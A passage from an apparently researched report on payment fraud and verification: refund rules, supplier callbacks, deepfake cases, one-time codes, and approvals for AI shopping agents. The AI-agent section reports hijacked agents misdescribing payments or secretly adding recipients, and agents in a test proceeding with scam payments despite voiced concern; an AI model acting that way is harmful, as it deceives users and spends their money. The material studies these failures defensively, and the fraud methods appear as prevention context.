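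Neither source separates out frauds in which criminals used AI. Frontier Economics suggests that fraud might have grown without the refund rule, partly because criminals now have AI tools. If so, the rule prevented more than £73m of fraud a year, but Frontier could not estimate how much more.

### Did criminals switch to easier frauds?

Between 2021 and 2025, redirection losses fell by £145m and payee losses rose by £138m. The similarity between these amounts is probably a coincidence. The yearly figures don't support a simple swap from one fraud to the other, because both types of loss fell between 2021 and 2023, redirection by £86m and payee by £37m. Payee fraud grew after that, and some criminals may have taken time to change their methods.

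There is better evidence that fraudsters adapted in other ways. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed thought fraud had moved at least partly to other payment methods. Some firms said that after they tightened controls on large payments, fraudsters asked victims for several smaller ones. Balasubramaniam and colleagues, whom Frontier Economics also cites, studied 1.19 million posts from criminal forums and found more discussion of ways around anti-fraud technology after firms deployed it.

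Losses on international payments rose from £25.9m in 2023 to £69.6m in 2025, according to UK Finance. Foreign accounts attract fraudsters because neither the British name check nor the refund rule applies to them. Frontier Economics estimates that personal accounts lost £39m more on international payments in 2025 than in 2023. Nobody knows how much of that increase the refund rule caused, but if it caused all of it, the increase would cancel just over half of the £73m reduction in domestic scam losses.

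Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from an estimated £59m to £153m, and the refund rule doesn't cover them either. But they were already rising before the regulator finalised the rule, and they dipped slightly after it took effect, so displacement is a less convincing explanation here.

Because criminals can switch between redirection and payee fraud, we can use the split between the two to see which lies the checks are good at exposing, but not to work out how much fraud there would be without the checks.

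### Businesses are still losing money to redirection

Business accounts are another test of the refund rule, since it excludes all businesses and charities except the smallest. The totals below are sums of UK Finance's figures, in millions of pounds.

| Redirection losses | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 221.4 | 135.4 | 95.6 |
| Business accounts | 62.8 | 62.7 | 43.7 |

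Personal losses fell by 39% between 2021 and 2023, while business losses did not change. This is evidence against name checks as the main cause of the fall, unless businesses used them less or ignored them more often. Public campaigns and monitoring designed around personal customers explain the difference better. Business losses then fell by 30% over the next two years, even though most businesses could not claim refunds under the new rule. They may have benefited from systems that banks built to limit how much they had to refund other customers.

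Redirection still made up 58% of APP losses on business accounts in 2025, compared with 19% on personal accounts. UK Finance points out that businesses regularly make large payments, so a fraudulent one is harder to spot. Businesses also bore 68% of losses to invoice and mandate fraud, although a company paying an existing supplier usually has a phone number on file for someone who could expose the fraud.

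## How well do callbacks work, and how do they fail?

Most large American companies say they make callbacks, yet business email compromise still costs victims about $3 billion a year. This is partly because employees can skip the callbacks their company's policy requires, or can make the call and reach the wrong person.

### What a sound callback involves

When a supplier emails to say it has changed banks, Nacha's *Response Action Plan Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends out-of-band verification of the change. Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the American network that carries payroll and many supplier payments. The old account should stay in the payment system until somebody has confirmed the change, so that a routine payment run can't send money to the new one.

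The employee then takes the supplier's phone number from the company's own records, as West Bank advises. If the company has no number on file, the FBI suggests looking one up independently, and Nacha mentions public directories as a source.

A number on file is only as trustworthy as the process for changing it, as the altered supplier record in McGrathNicol's case showed. *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, issued by American bank regulators through the FFIEC, lists callbacks to a "pre-established phone number" as one way to check a person who wants a password reset. It also recommends stronger identity checks on anyone who asks to change contact information. This guidance concerns people who use banks' own systems, but a company could apply the same rule to its supplier records. If a supplier's phone number changed last month, a call to that number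 is poor evidence that a new request to change the supplier's bank account is genuine.

The payer has to place the call because fraudsters can make a familiar name or number appear on the recipient's screen. Nacha therefore advises anyone who receives a change request by phone to call the requester back on a known number. It also helps if the employee who calls back hasn't been corresponding with the supposed supplier, because the fraudster has had less chance to influence that employee.

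Once someone answers, the employee should confirm that it is the right person, for which Nacha suggests a passcode or passphrase. The employee should then say that a request to change bank details has arrived and ask whether the supplier sent it. If the supplier did, asking the contact to state the new account number is safer than reading it out, since a busy person may agree to a number without checking it. Explaining the reason for the call also makes the contact less likely to treat it as routine, as Mobius's director did.

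MOREnet's *Verify Before Trust*, advice for financial staff, recommends that a second employee review any change to a payment account and that staff document the verification each time. A useful record would include the number dialled, its source, who answered and what they said. The reviewer could then judge whether the call was a good check, whereas a ticked box marked "supplier called" would show only that a call took place.

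Companies also need a rule for when the call is inconvenient. Nacha recommends two approvers for certain transactions, with deputies in case either is away. Without a deputy, an employee may have to choose between missing a deadline and skipping the check. Urgency is a poor reason to waive the call, because it can be a sign of fraud. The warning signs in FinCEN's *Advisory to Financial Institutions on E-Mail Compromise Fraud Schemes* (2016), from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, include instructions marked "Urgent", "Secret" or "Confidential" and instructions that leave the bank little time to confirm them. The executive who appears to have ordered the payment shouldn't be able to waive the call either, since they may be an impostor. If nobody can reach the contact, the payment should wait.

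### How common are callbacks, and do they reduce losses?

The best figures on callback use come from the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a trade body for corporate treasury staff. In January 2026 it surveyed 465 of them about which controls against business email compromise their organisations used and how effective they thought each one was (AFP, 2026).

| Control | Organisations using it | Rated "very effective" |
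|---|---|---|
| Calling an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
| Rules against starting payments on the basis of an email | 91% | 53% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

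Callbacks had the best rating, and hardly anyone called them ineffective. But these ratings are opinions, and AFP does not compare them with losses. A treasurer whose company has never lost money may credit callbacks with stopping frauds that would have failed anyway.

The 94% figure also measures policy, so it doesn't show how often employees follow the procedure or where they get the phone number. It doesn't represent all businesses either, since about 59% of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. A small firm with one bookkeeper is probably less likely to have a written procedure or a second person to review the change.

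AFP reports that business email compromise affected 74% of organisations in 2025. This figure includes failed attempts, so it measures exposure. The chart's heading suggests that the figure covers only organisations that had experienced attempted or successful payment fraud. If so, the share of all respondents would be about 56%.

AFP also says that 20 of every 100 attempts by fraudsters succeed. The figure appears in a discussion of all payment fraud, including forged cheques, so it isn't a failure rate for callbacks. AFP doesn't explain how it counted attempts, and the real success rate is probably lower because treasury staff can't count the emails that a spam filter deleted or a colleague ignored.

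Losses to business email compromise have changed little in recent years. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, victims reported $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Over the same period complaints rose from about 21,500 to 24,800, so the average loss fell from roughly $137,000 to $123,000. Companies may have become better at protecting their largest payments, or more victims of small frauds may have come forward. The victims also include home buyers, who are unlikely to have a callback policy. (AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) gives the annual loss as roughly $30 billion, ten times the FBI's figure, which looks like a slip.)

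Very little of this evidence comes from fraud known to involve AI. Only 135 of the complaints about business email compromise in 2025 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30.3 million, or 1% of the losses. This is probably an undercount, because victims often can't tell whether software wrote an email or generated a voice. In AFP's survey, 6% of respondents reported a confirmed incident involving a deepfake (AI-generated audio or video that imitates a real person), but 40% weren't sure whether they had experienced one.

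No published study appears to compare loss rates between companies that make callbacks and companies that don't. AFP's survey would be a poor basis for one because 94% of organisations in it use callbacks, which leaves fewer than 30 respondents in the comparison group. Those few would probably differ from the rest in other ways. A company may also adopt callbacks because it has just lost money, which would make callbacks look less effective than they are. Insurers have claims from both kinds of company and could compare them after allowing for size and industry, but no such analysis seems to be public.

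So the size of the effect is unknown. The evidence about how callbacks fail is better, because companies that lose money sometimes end up in court with their insurers.

### Nobody makes the call

American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer, emailed a Chinese supplier in 2015 to ask for its outstanding invoices. A fraudster posing as the supplier replied that, because of an audit, the company should pay into a different account. American Tooling sent about $834,000 without checking the new details with the supplier. The payments looked normal because the company already did business with the supplier and owed it money.

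Fraudsters can also time their requests so that a callback will be difficult. Nacha (2019) describes criminals who take over an executive's email account, study the executive's habits and contacts, and wait until the executive is travelling before they send payment instructions. The trip makes it harder to reach the one person who could deny sending the request, and it gives the fraudster a believable reason for using email.

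An employee who has tried and failed to reach the executive may tell the bank so. FinCEN's warning signs include cases where a customer's instructions rest entirely on emails from executives or lawyers and the employee admits they could not verify them. The bank then knows that the independent check never took place, even if the employee still wants the payment to go out.

### The fraudster answers

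In March 2013 a caller told the Scottish office of Apache, a Texas oil company, that she represented its supplier Petrofac, and asked Apache to pay Petrofac through a new bank account. An employee replied that Apache would need the request on Petrofac letterhead. A week later the letter came by email from an address at petrofacltd.com, though Petrofac's real domain was petrofac.com. An Apache employee called the number on the letterhead and concluded that the request was authentic, and a second employee approved the change.

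Apache sent about $7 million to the new account before it learned that Petrofac hadn't received the money. It recovered much of the money but put its remaining loss at about $2.4 million. These details come from the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), a federal appeal over whether Apache's insurer had to cover the loss.

Apache had asked for a formal letter, made a phone call and used a second approver, but the fraudsters supplied the evidence for all three. The first employee had told them what to forge by asking for letterhead. The second approver may have assumed that a colleague had already verified the change. A record showing that the phone number came from the letter would have given the approver a reason to question the change.

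The Fifth Circuit had no doubt that a properly directed call would have stopped the fraud. The court was inferring what would have happened, and it noted that the evidence before it was very limited. Still, a clear conversation with Petrofac would very likely have exposed the fraud. The court ruled for the insurer because the policy covered computer fraud and the email was "merely incidental" to a payment that Apache had authorised.

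A respondent to AFP's survey described the same mistake. Someone posing as a client sent new bank details, and the accounts payable team "called the number on the email to confirm" them. The company avoided a loss only by luck. Its system failed to record the new details properly, so the first payment went to the correct account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, but the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires and the money came back. The company spoke to the real client only after that. A survey that counted only losses would record this case as a success, even though the callback failed.

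Fraudsters sometimes make the call themselves. *Cybercriminals Trick Victims into Transferring Funds to "Reverse" Instant Payments*, from the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), describes a scheme that starts with a text made to look like a fraud alert from the victim's bank. The text asks whether the victim tried to send, say, $5,000. If they reply "No", another text says that a fraud specialist will contact them. The fraudster then calls from what appears to be the bank's real support number. The victim is expecting the call and may feel that they started the conversation.

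This kind of spoofing changes the number the victim sees on an incoming call but doesn't redirect calls the victim makes, so someone who hangs up and dials the bank's number should reach the bank. That is why IC3 recommends contacting the fraud department on a number from the bank's official website or documents.

British fraudsters found a way around that advice on landlines. If the caller stayed connected, the line could remain open for a while after the other person hung up. A fraudster posing as the bank or the police would urge the victim to hang up and ring the number on their bank card. The fraudster would then stay on the line, sometimes playing a recorded dialling tone, so the victim dialled the right number but was still talking to the fraudsters. Phone companies have since shortened the delay to a few seconds, and using a different phone avoids the problem.

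A criminal can also capture a mobile number with a SIM swap, by getting the phone company to transfer the number to their own SIM card. A callback to a supplier's correct number would then reach the criminal. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, and the number of complaints has fallen slightly since 2023. The figures don't show how many of these involved a callback, and criminals often want the number for the login codes sent to it. But the losses are well under 1% of those from business email compromise, and it is much easier to put a phone number in an email and wait for someone to call it, so captured numbers are unlikely to explain many failed callbacks.

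### The change goes through before the call

Even a correct call can come too late. Another of AFP's respondents described a fraudster who took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed every normal approval step. The fraudster also asked for a change of bank details, and somebody entered the new account in the system before the treasury team could confirm it.

The company's treasury team was responsible for confirming the change, but the payment system could activate the new account before they did. A call made after that could reveal the fraud but couldn't prevent a payment that had already gone out. A company can fix this by keeping new details inactive until someone other than the person who entered them has recorded the result of the call.

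### The person who answers has been deceived too

Banks sometimes ask a business customer to confirm an unusual payment. This reaches the real customer, but the employee who answers may already believe the fraudster.

That happened to Principle Solutions, an American company, in July 2015. Its controller received an email that appeared to come from the managing director. According to Hall Booth Smith's *Proximate Cause Determination Kept from Jury in $1.7M Coverage Case*, the sender described a confidential acquisition and told the controller to be discreet and work only with an outside lawyer in London. LexBlog's *Insurer on the Hook for Loss Resulting from Phishing Scheme* (2019) recounts that the "lawyer" emailed transfer instructions five minutes later, then phoned to repeat that the managing director had approved the transfer.

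The same fraudsters had arranged both the email and the phone call, but the call may have felt like confirmation because it came from a second person through a second channel. The controller ordered a transfer of more than $1.7 million to a bank in China.

Wells Fargo's fraud prevention service put the payment on hold and asked the controller whether it was legitimate. She asked the supposed lawyer and passed the answer on to the bank, which then released the money. The check failed because the controller, though honest, was relying on the fraudsters for her answer.

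The controller could have exposed the lie by asking the managing director, but the instructions to be discreet and to deal only with the lawyer gave the controller a reason not to. Principle's bank had no such instructions, and a call from the bank to the managing director would probably have ended the fraud. FinCEN's advisory, published the following year, suggests that banks verify suspicious instructions by contacting others who are authorised to conduct the transaction.

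The insurer, Ironshore, refused to cover the loss. Insurance Journal's *Court Rules Events After Email Instruction Don’t Erase Claim for Phishing Loss* (2019) reported that a split Eleventh Circuit panel ruled against Ironshore, finding that the phone calls and the bank's intervention did not break the link between the fraudulent email and the loss. Apache had lost its case under a differently worded policy. A company therefore can't assume that its insurance will or won't pay when a callback fails.

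A bank is better able to catch fraud when it has its own evidence about the destination account. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudster posing as a title company, and the FBI worked with banks to freeze the receiving account. The following month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank whether the instructions were valid. They were fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the wire. This check didn't depend on the payer becoming suspicious, but it worked only because there had been an earlier victim and the fraudsters reused the account.

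### Two deepfakes: Arup and Ferrari

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video meeting where the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else in the meeting was fake, and the fraudsters had probably prepared the video in advance from public footage. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

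Six months later, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They came from an unfamiliar number and described a confidential acquisition. In a phone call, someone convincingly imitated Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent, and said the deal was too sensitive for his usual number. The executive thought the voice sounded slightly mechanical and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing, Bloomberg reported.

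Both targets were suspicious, and neither seems to have begun by contacting the supposed sender through a known channel. The Arup employee let a meeting that the fraudsters had arranged settle the doubt. The target at Principle made the same mistake by accepting the false lawyer's phone call, which was less convincing evidence. At Arup, calling the chief financial officer's usual number before the first transfer would have tested the story.

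The Ferrari executive stayed on the fraudster's call and asked a question that the fraudster couldn't answer. This was a good test of identity, but it wasn't out-of-band verification. It worked because the question was about a recent and apparently private recommendation from Vigna. If Vigna had made it by email, a fraudster with access to his mailbox might have known the answer. In the fake bank scheme IC3 described, callers often had victims' past addresses, Social Security numbers and the last four digits of their accounts, and used them as proof that they were genuine. The FFIEC warns that reliable methods of verifying identity generally don't depend solely on questions about what a person knows.

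The executive also had to become suspicious before asking. A passphrase the two people had agreed on in advance and used for every such request wouldn't depend on hearing a flaw in the voice, an advantage that will matter more as cloned voices improve. Only 42% of AFP's respondents used passcodes for wire transfers, less than half the share that used callbacks.

Two well-publicised cases can't show which method works more often, since companies rarely announce failed fraud attempts. They also aren't evidence about AI agents, because people appear to have planned and run both frauds, using AI for the faces and voices.

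Some companies have responded to deepfakes by adding video checks. A former treasurer told AFP that after someone used a deepfake to request a wire payment over Slack, a workplace messaging service, the company required new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. AFP lists recorded video among the methods that are harder to fake. The Arup case is a reason to doubt this, unless the company places the call itself using contact details it already trusts. It may not have any for a new supplier, in which case the recording will mainly help investigators after the money has gone.

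## What do people check when a one-time code or approval request arrives?

A finance clerk can phone a supplier before paying, but few people make a similar check before buying something online. Instead, the bank checks with the customer by sending a code or an approval request to their phone. The bank is relying on the customer to spot fraud, which works only if they compare what the bank shows them with what they meant to pay.

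### Linking a code to one payment

Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010) describe the text-message version in *Display Security for Online Transactions*. The customer enters a payment on a computer, which sends it to the bank. The bank texts back the amount and account number it received, together with a code. If the details are right, the customer types the code into the computer and the bank makes the payment; otherwise, the customer stops.

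The text message stops a thief who has only the password. It also helps against malware that changes the account number on its way to the bank, because the bank copies the number from the instruction it received, so the criminal's account number will appear in the text.

European rules require this kind of link for remote payments and call it dynamic linking. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) summarises the rule: the code must be tied to a specific amount and payee, the payer must see both, and the code must stop working if either changes. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU. An approval in a banking app can make the same link without a code by showing the customer "£240 to Northgate Tyres" above a button.

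Dynamic linking limits what a fraudster can do with a code, but it doesn't make the code safe to share. Suppose a fraudster sets up a £500 purchase with stolen card details, then phones the cardholder and asks for the code. The fraudster can't use the code for a £5,000 purchase somewhere else, but can use it for the £500 one. To stop this, the cardholder has to read the text and notice that it describes a purchase they aren't making.

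Some codes approve a device rather than a payment. UK Finance reports that criminals use the codes they extract to register digital wallets, as well as to make single purchases. A customer who gives away a wallet code has no amount or payee to check, and the thief may be able to use the card more than once.

A fraudster can also prepare someone for the code before it arrives. *Web password recovery* (2018) describes a dishonest website that tells a new user to expect a verification code, while its operator asks a different, genuine site to reset that user's password. The genuine site sends a code, and the user, who was expecting one, types it into the dishonest site. The paper's only defence is for the message to name the site the code is for. This is hard to do clearly in a 160-character text, and it works only if the user notices the name.

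### Do people notice when the details are wrong?

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested whether people check the account number before confirming a payment. Participants used a simulated online bank and confirmed payments with texted codes. In some payments, the researchers changed the account number, as malware would. An "obvious" attack changed five or more digits and a "stealthy" one changed a single digit, according to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*. Three of the researchers reported in a 2010 paper that 21% of participants missed a change to half the digits, and that 61% of the one-digit changes succeeded.

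The 21% figure is more useful because a criminal would rarely control an account whose number is one digit away from the real payee's. The stealthy attack therefore mainly tests eyesight and patience. Participants may have been less careful than real customers because their own money wasn't at risk. But they also had an easier task than many fraud victims, because nobody had given them a reason to expect a different number.

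Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the customer use a phone to photograph the payment on the computer screen, and that software compare it with the bank's text. In a trial, 12 people took 60 photographs, and the software converted 49 to text correctly. Phone cameras and text recognition have improved greatly since 2010, and a computer doesn't become less accurate with repetition, as people can. But this only solves the malware problem. If a fraudster has persuaded the customer to type in the fraudster's account number, the photograph and the bank's text will match.

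Later experiments have looked at other kinds of approval instead of repeating this one. Markert, Golla and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, studied 229 people. Some received a notification after logging in to an account, and others received one when they had not logged in, as if an intruder had. Participants recognised their own logins, but the researchers concluded that users needed more help to stop malicious ones.

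Cryptocurrency wallets are more comparable to payments, because the owner has to sign each request and usually can't reverse it. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, showed experienced wallet users six simulated requests. One group saw a copy of an ordinary wallet screen, which often displays raw technical data. The other group also saw a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label.

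| Request | Signed on ordinary screen | Signed with explanation and label |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |
| Unlimited access to the user's tokens | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary login | 61.5% | 86.3% |

People who saw the explanations were also more willing to sign the harmless login, so they weren't just refusing more often. However, the labels marked dangerous requests as high risk, so participants may have followed the label without understanding the request. The paper reports 64 people per group, but its percentages fit groups of about 52 and 51. With groups of that size, about 17 people signed the phishing request on the ordinary screen and nine with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for unlimited access is much stronger.

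A clear prompt doesn't help someone who approves it without reading it. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Banking app prompt contained clear warnings that transaction was a scam* (2026) describes the case of Manuel, a New Zealander who was selling something on an online marketplace. A supposed buyer sent him a link to a fake postal website and then a fake bank website, where he entered his card details, believing he had to in order to be paid. His real bank then sent a prompt to his app asking him to check a transaction. The prompt showed an overseas merchant and a foreign-currency amount, but Manuel approved it without reading it and paid $4,112 for somebody's hotel booking in Dubai.

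The approval request reached Manuel on the right device and contained enough information to expose the fraud, but he thought he already knew what it was for. The ombudsman decided that a reasonable person would have read the prompt, so the bank did not have to refund him. Alzomai and colleagues argued, by contrast, that if a significant proportion of customers can't use a check correctly, banks shouldn't assume that customers are responsible for every payment confirmed with a code. Their participants' mistakes were more excusable than Manuel's, though, because comparing account numbers is harder than noticing a hotel in Dubai.

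### Smaller losses, more cases

Card fraud figures give some idea of how well these checks work at scale. In remote purchase fraud, a criminal uses stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post. UK Finance counts each defrauded card as one case.

| Year | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.44 million | £432.3m | £300 |
| 2018 | 2.05 million | £506.4m | £247 |
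| 2021 | 2.43 million | £412.5m | £170 |
| 2023 | 2.13 million | £360.5m | £169 |
| 2025 | 3.20 million | £423.5m | £132 |

The 3,196,962 cases in 2025 were a record and more than double the number in 2016, but criminals took slightly less money in total. UK Finance says one-time codes and stronger customer authentication have reduced the average loss.

The timing only partly supports this. More than three quarters of the fall in the average loss had happened by 2021, but British banks didn't have to enforce the stronger checks on online card purchases until March 2022. Some banks were already using codes, which may have contributed to the earlier fall, but better monitoring may have too. Cases and losses were both lower in 2023 than in 2021, as one would expect if the new requirement helped, but cases then rose by 50% over the next two years.

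A check can reduce the size of frauds without reducing their number. Banks and shops may skip the code for many small or low-risk purchases, so a thief with stolen card details can still make small purchases without speaking to the cardholder. For an expensive purchase, the thief more often needs a code and has to spend time deceiving the cardholder to get it. Criminals who earn less from each card have a reason to use more cards. UK Finance doesn't publish how many of the 2025 frauds involved a code, so its figures don't show how much of the growth came from small purchases that avoided the check and how much from customers who gave their codes away.

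Approving a payment in an app leaves no code for the customer to read out, but a fraudster can still tell the customer to approve it. Delesalle and Davey (2026), in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*, analysed British bank payments that customers started through third-party services. Payments approved in a banking app had a lower fraud rate than those approved in a web browser, although fraud was growing faster in the app. The two groups may differ in their customers and purchases, so the comparison doesn't establish that the app caused the lower rate. More than two thirds of the fraud was authorised push payment (APP) fraud, so in most cases the real customer approved the payment.

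Fraudsters have even exploited the switch to app approvals. Emirates Islamic's *Push approval scams explained* warns customers about fake urgent messages telling them to activate these approvals.

### A text that vouches for the caller

A code or app approval helps the bank check the customer, but customers often have no equally good way to check the bank, and a fraudster can offer them an unreliable one. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Scammers told Parminder to move money from his bank account*, a caller claiming to be from Parminder's bank said there had been some odd payments from his account. Parminder saw nothing unusual in his online banking, so he asked for proof. The caller told him to look at his texts, where he found one that seemed to confirm the caller's identity. Parminder then moved his money to a "safe account".

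The ombudsman wrote this case study with the Payment Systems Regulator to illustrate the refund rules, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It also doesn't explain where the text came from. The fraudster could have sent it under the bank's name, or triggered a genuine one from the bank by trying to log in. Even a genuine text would have shown only that someone had triggered it, not that the caller worked for the bank.

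Parminder made two sensible attempts to check the story. His online banking contradicted the caller, but he kept listening. The text came through a different channel from the phone call, but the caller had chosen it as proof and knew what Parminder would find. Ringing the bank himself would have been a much better test.

### When an AI assistant prepares the payment

An AI agent that shops for its user complicates the approval, because the user may not have chosen the seller, seen the website or worked out why the payment is necessary. Users know what they asked for, but often rely on the agent for these other details.

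Payment companies have concentrated on recording what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses digitally signed records called mandates. The security study *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) describes three. The intent mandate records what the user wants to buy, the cart mandate records the items and price, and the payment mandate authorises the payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026) instead describes checkout and payment mandates, each with an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets terms for purchases the assistant will make while the user is away, and a closed mandate covers a single purchase.

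AP2 ties the checkout and payment mandates to a checkout that the merchant has signed, so verification fails if someone uses the payment mandate for a different checkout. This extends dynamic linking from an amount and a payee to the contents of the basket. The user can sign a mandate with their own credential, or a trusted agent provider can sign it with a key it holds. If the provider signs, the record is only as accurate as the provider's understanding of what the user wanted.

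Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes in 2025, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both give the agent a token instead of the card number, and the network can tie that token to the agent and to limits the customer has set.

These records help in a dispute and make it harder to change a purchase after the user has approved it, but they can't show that the purchase was a good idea. *Whispers of Wealth* says that AP2 "does not guarantee that the information used to construct mandates is trustworthy".

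How well an approval screen protects the user depends heavily on who writes its text. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a request can arrive on the user's own phone and still contain the agent's description of its next action. A hijacked agent could describe the payment the user wants while preparing a different one. They built a separate system, outside the agent's control, that writes the approval text from the actual instruction and then carries out only that instruction.

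To test this, they asked 15 language models to act as approvers. In one example, the user had asked for an email to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw text written from the real instruction. Across all the attacks tested, the models caught 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the independent text. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. A second device gave no measurable improvement over a trustworthy confirmation on the agent's own machine, so independent text mattered more in these tests than a separate screen. However, all the approvers were language models, which may read an approval request more thoroughly than a person who has seen twenty that day.

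In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions about requests from AI agents. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

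| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Exact details helped, but people still approved more than two fifths of the unsafe requests. This isn't surprising, because two thirds of the violations depended on earlier steps. Dynamic linking has the same limit, since it shows the payer the action but not the history behind it. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the improvement over the log could be chance. The better screens also took longer to use. A typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the consequence spelled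 out. People would probably pay less attention in everyday use, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe.

An assistant might read a fraudulent email, tell its user that their plumber has changed banks, and prepare an £800 payment to the new account. An independent approval screen would expose a hijacked assistant that displayed the plumber's old account number while paying a new one. But here the screen accurately shows £800 going to the account the user was told about, so the user approves it. They would have to phone the plumber to discover the lie. Nobody in these experiments had an assistant arguing for the payment, so this example relies on what human fraudsters already do when they explain an unfamiliar account name in advance.

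An AI assistant can go ahead with a scam payment even if no one has hijacked it. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested AI agents on scam websites. After raising a concern, the agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), but in only 3 of 360 episodes involving credentials, card details or wallet access. Of the 354 deceived agents that expressed concern, 317 cited the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

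If the agent then asks for approval, the user may assume that it has already looked into the seller, while the agent treats the user's request as enough reason to go ahead. Neither has checked with anyone else. Under an open mandate, the user doesn't review the final payment at all, because they approve the terms before the agent has found a seller. A £100 limit for running shoes would cap the loss, but it wouldn't stop a £90 payment to a fake shop.

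## How do fraudsters prepare victims for the bank's questions and warnings?

A bank that suspects fraud usually shows the customer a warning or asks why they are making the payment. Many fraudsters prepare the victim for this. They may predict the warning, turn the victim against the bank, supply an innocent purpose for the payment or insist on secrecy. In longer frauds, they have often built trust with small requests first. This preparation is the closest human precedent for an AI agent that shapes what a person expects before that person checks its claims. As far as the victims and banks could tell, the fraudsters in these cases were people.

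### Predicting the warning

*The Psychology of Scams*, by the consumer group Which?, gives the most detailed accounts. In July and August 2022, a research agency working for Which? interviewed 20 victims of APP fraud, five each from impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams. All had lost at least £500, and each described the fraud step by step for about 90 minutes. Such interviews can reveal how a fraud worked, but 20 people can't show how common any method is. Which? was also campaigning for compulsory refunds, so it had a reason to stress how hard the frauds were to resist.

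One victim, whom Which? calls Ruth, took a call from a man who said he worked in her bank's fraud department. When she asked how she could know he wasn't a fraudster, he listed some of her recent transactions. He then described each payment screen before she reached it, including the fraud warning, and told her how to get past it. She sent £9,000 to a "safe account".

As with a predicted name mismatch, the warning made the caller more believable. Ruth's reasoning was understandable, because a real bank employee would know what the screens looked like, but so would anyone with an account at the same bank.

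The caller told Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, that a warning would appear on her first payment and that he would remove it for the next one. The next payment showed no warning because her bank didn't repeat it for someone she had already paid. She took its absence as a sign that he controlled her account.

Both callers also encouraged their victims to check the story, in ways that couldn't stop the payment. Aliyah's caller told her to look up his number on the bank's website, where it matched because he had spoofed the bank's number. Ruth's caller said he had booked her an appointment at her branch for the following Monday, which reassured her because she could raise any doubts there. She discovered the fraud when she arrived and the branch had no record of the appointment, but by then she had sent the money.

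### Distrust and secrecy

Some fraudsters also try to make victims distrust the bank's staff. *Would I lie to you?*, a warning that the Australian bank ANZ published in August 2026, describes fraudsters who tell customers that the bank doesn't want them to profit from cryptocurrency. A customer who believes this may see a question as interference and a delay as proof that the fraudster was right. One ANZ employee said some customers come into the branch wearing headphones, or with a phone in their pocket, while someone tells them exactly what to say.

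Secrecy prevents friends and relatives from hearing the story, which they might also question. Remi, who lost £1,500 in an investment scam, believed the offer was open to only ten people and saw no reason to tell anyone else. Aliyah asked her sister to leave the room because her caller said the matter was too sensitive for anyone else to hear.

In romance scams, victims may keep the relationship secret without being asked. Francesca, who lost £5,000, told Which? that she hid her online relationship because she didn't want her family to think she was desperate. Another victim, Katie, learned the truth only after her brother found out about her relationship and messaged the man, who then blocked her.

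### Cover stories

A fraudster can also get the victim to hide what the payment is for. Bella's fraudster told her not to mention cryptocurrency in the payment reference, on the pretext that some countries restrict it. She thought the advice was meant to help her. Victims can therefore mislead a bank without feeling that they are lying.

Misleading a bank employee on the phone takes more effort. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, can listen to recordings of these calls and sometimes also sees the victim's messages to the fraudster. Three of its decisions show how much effort some victims put into misleading their bank.

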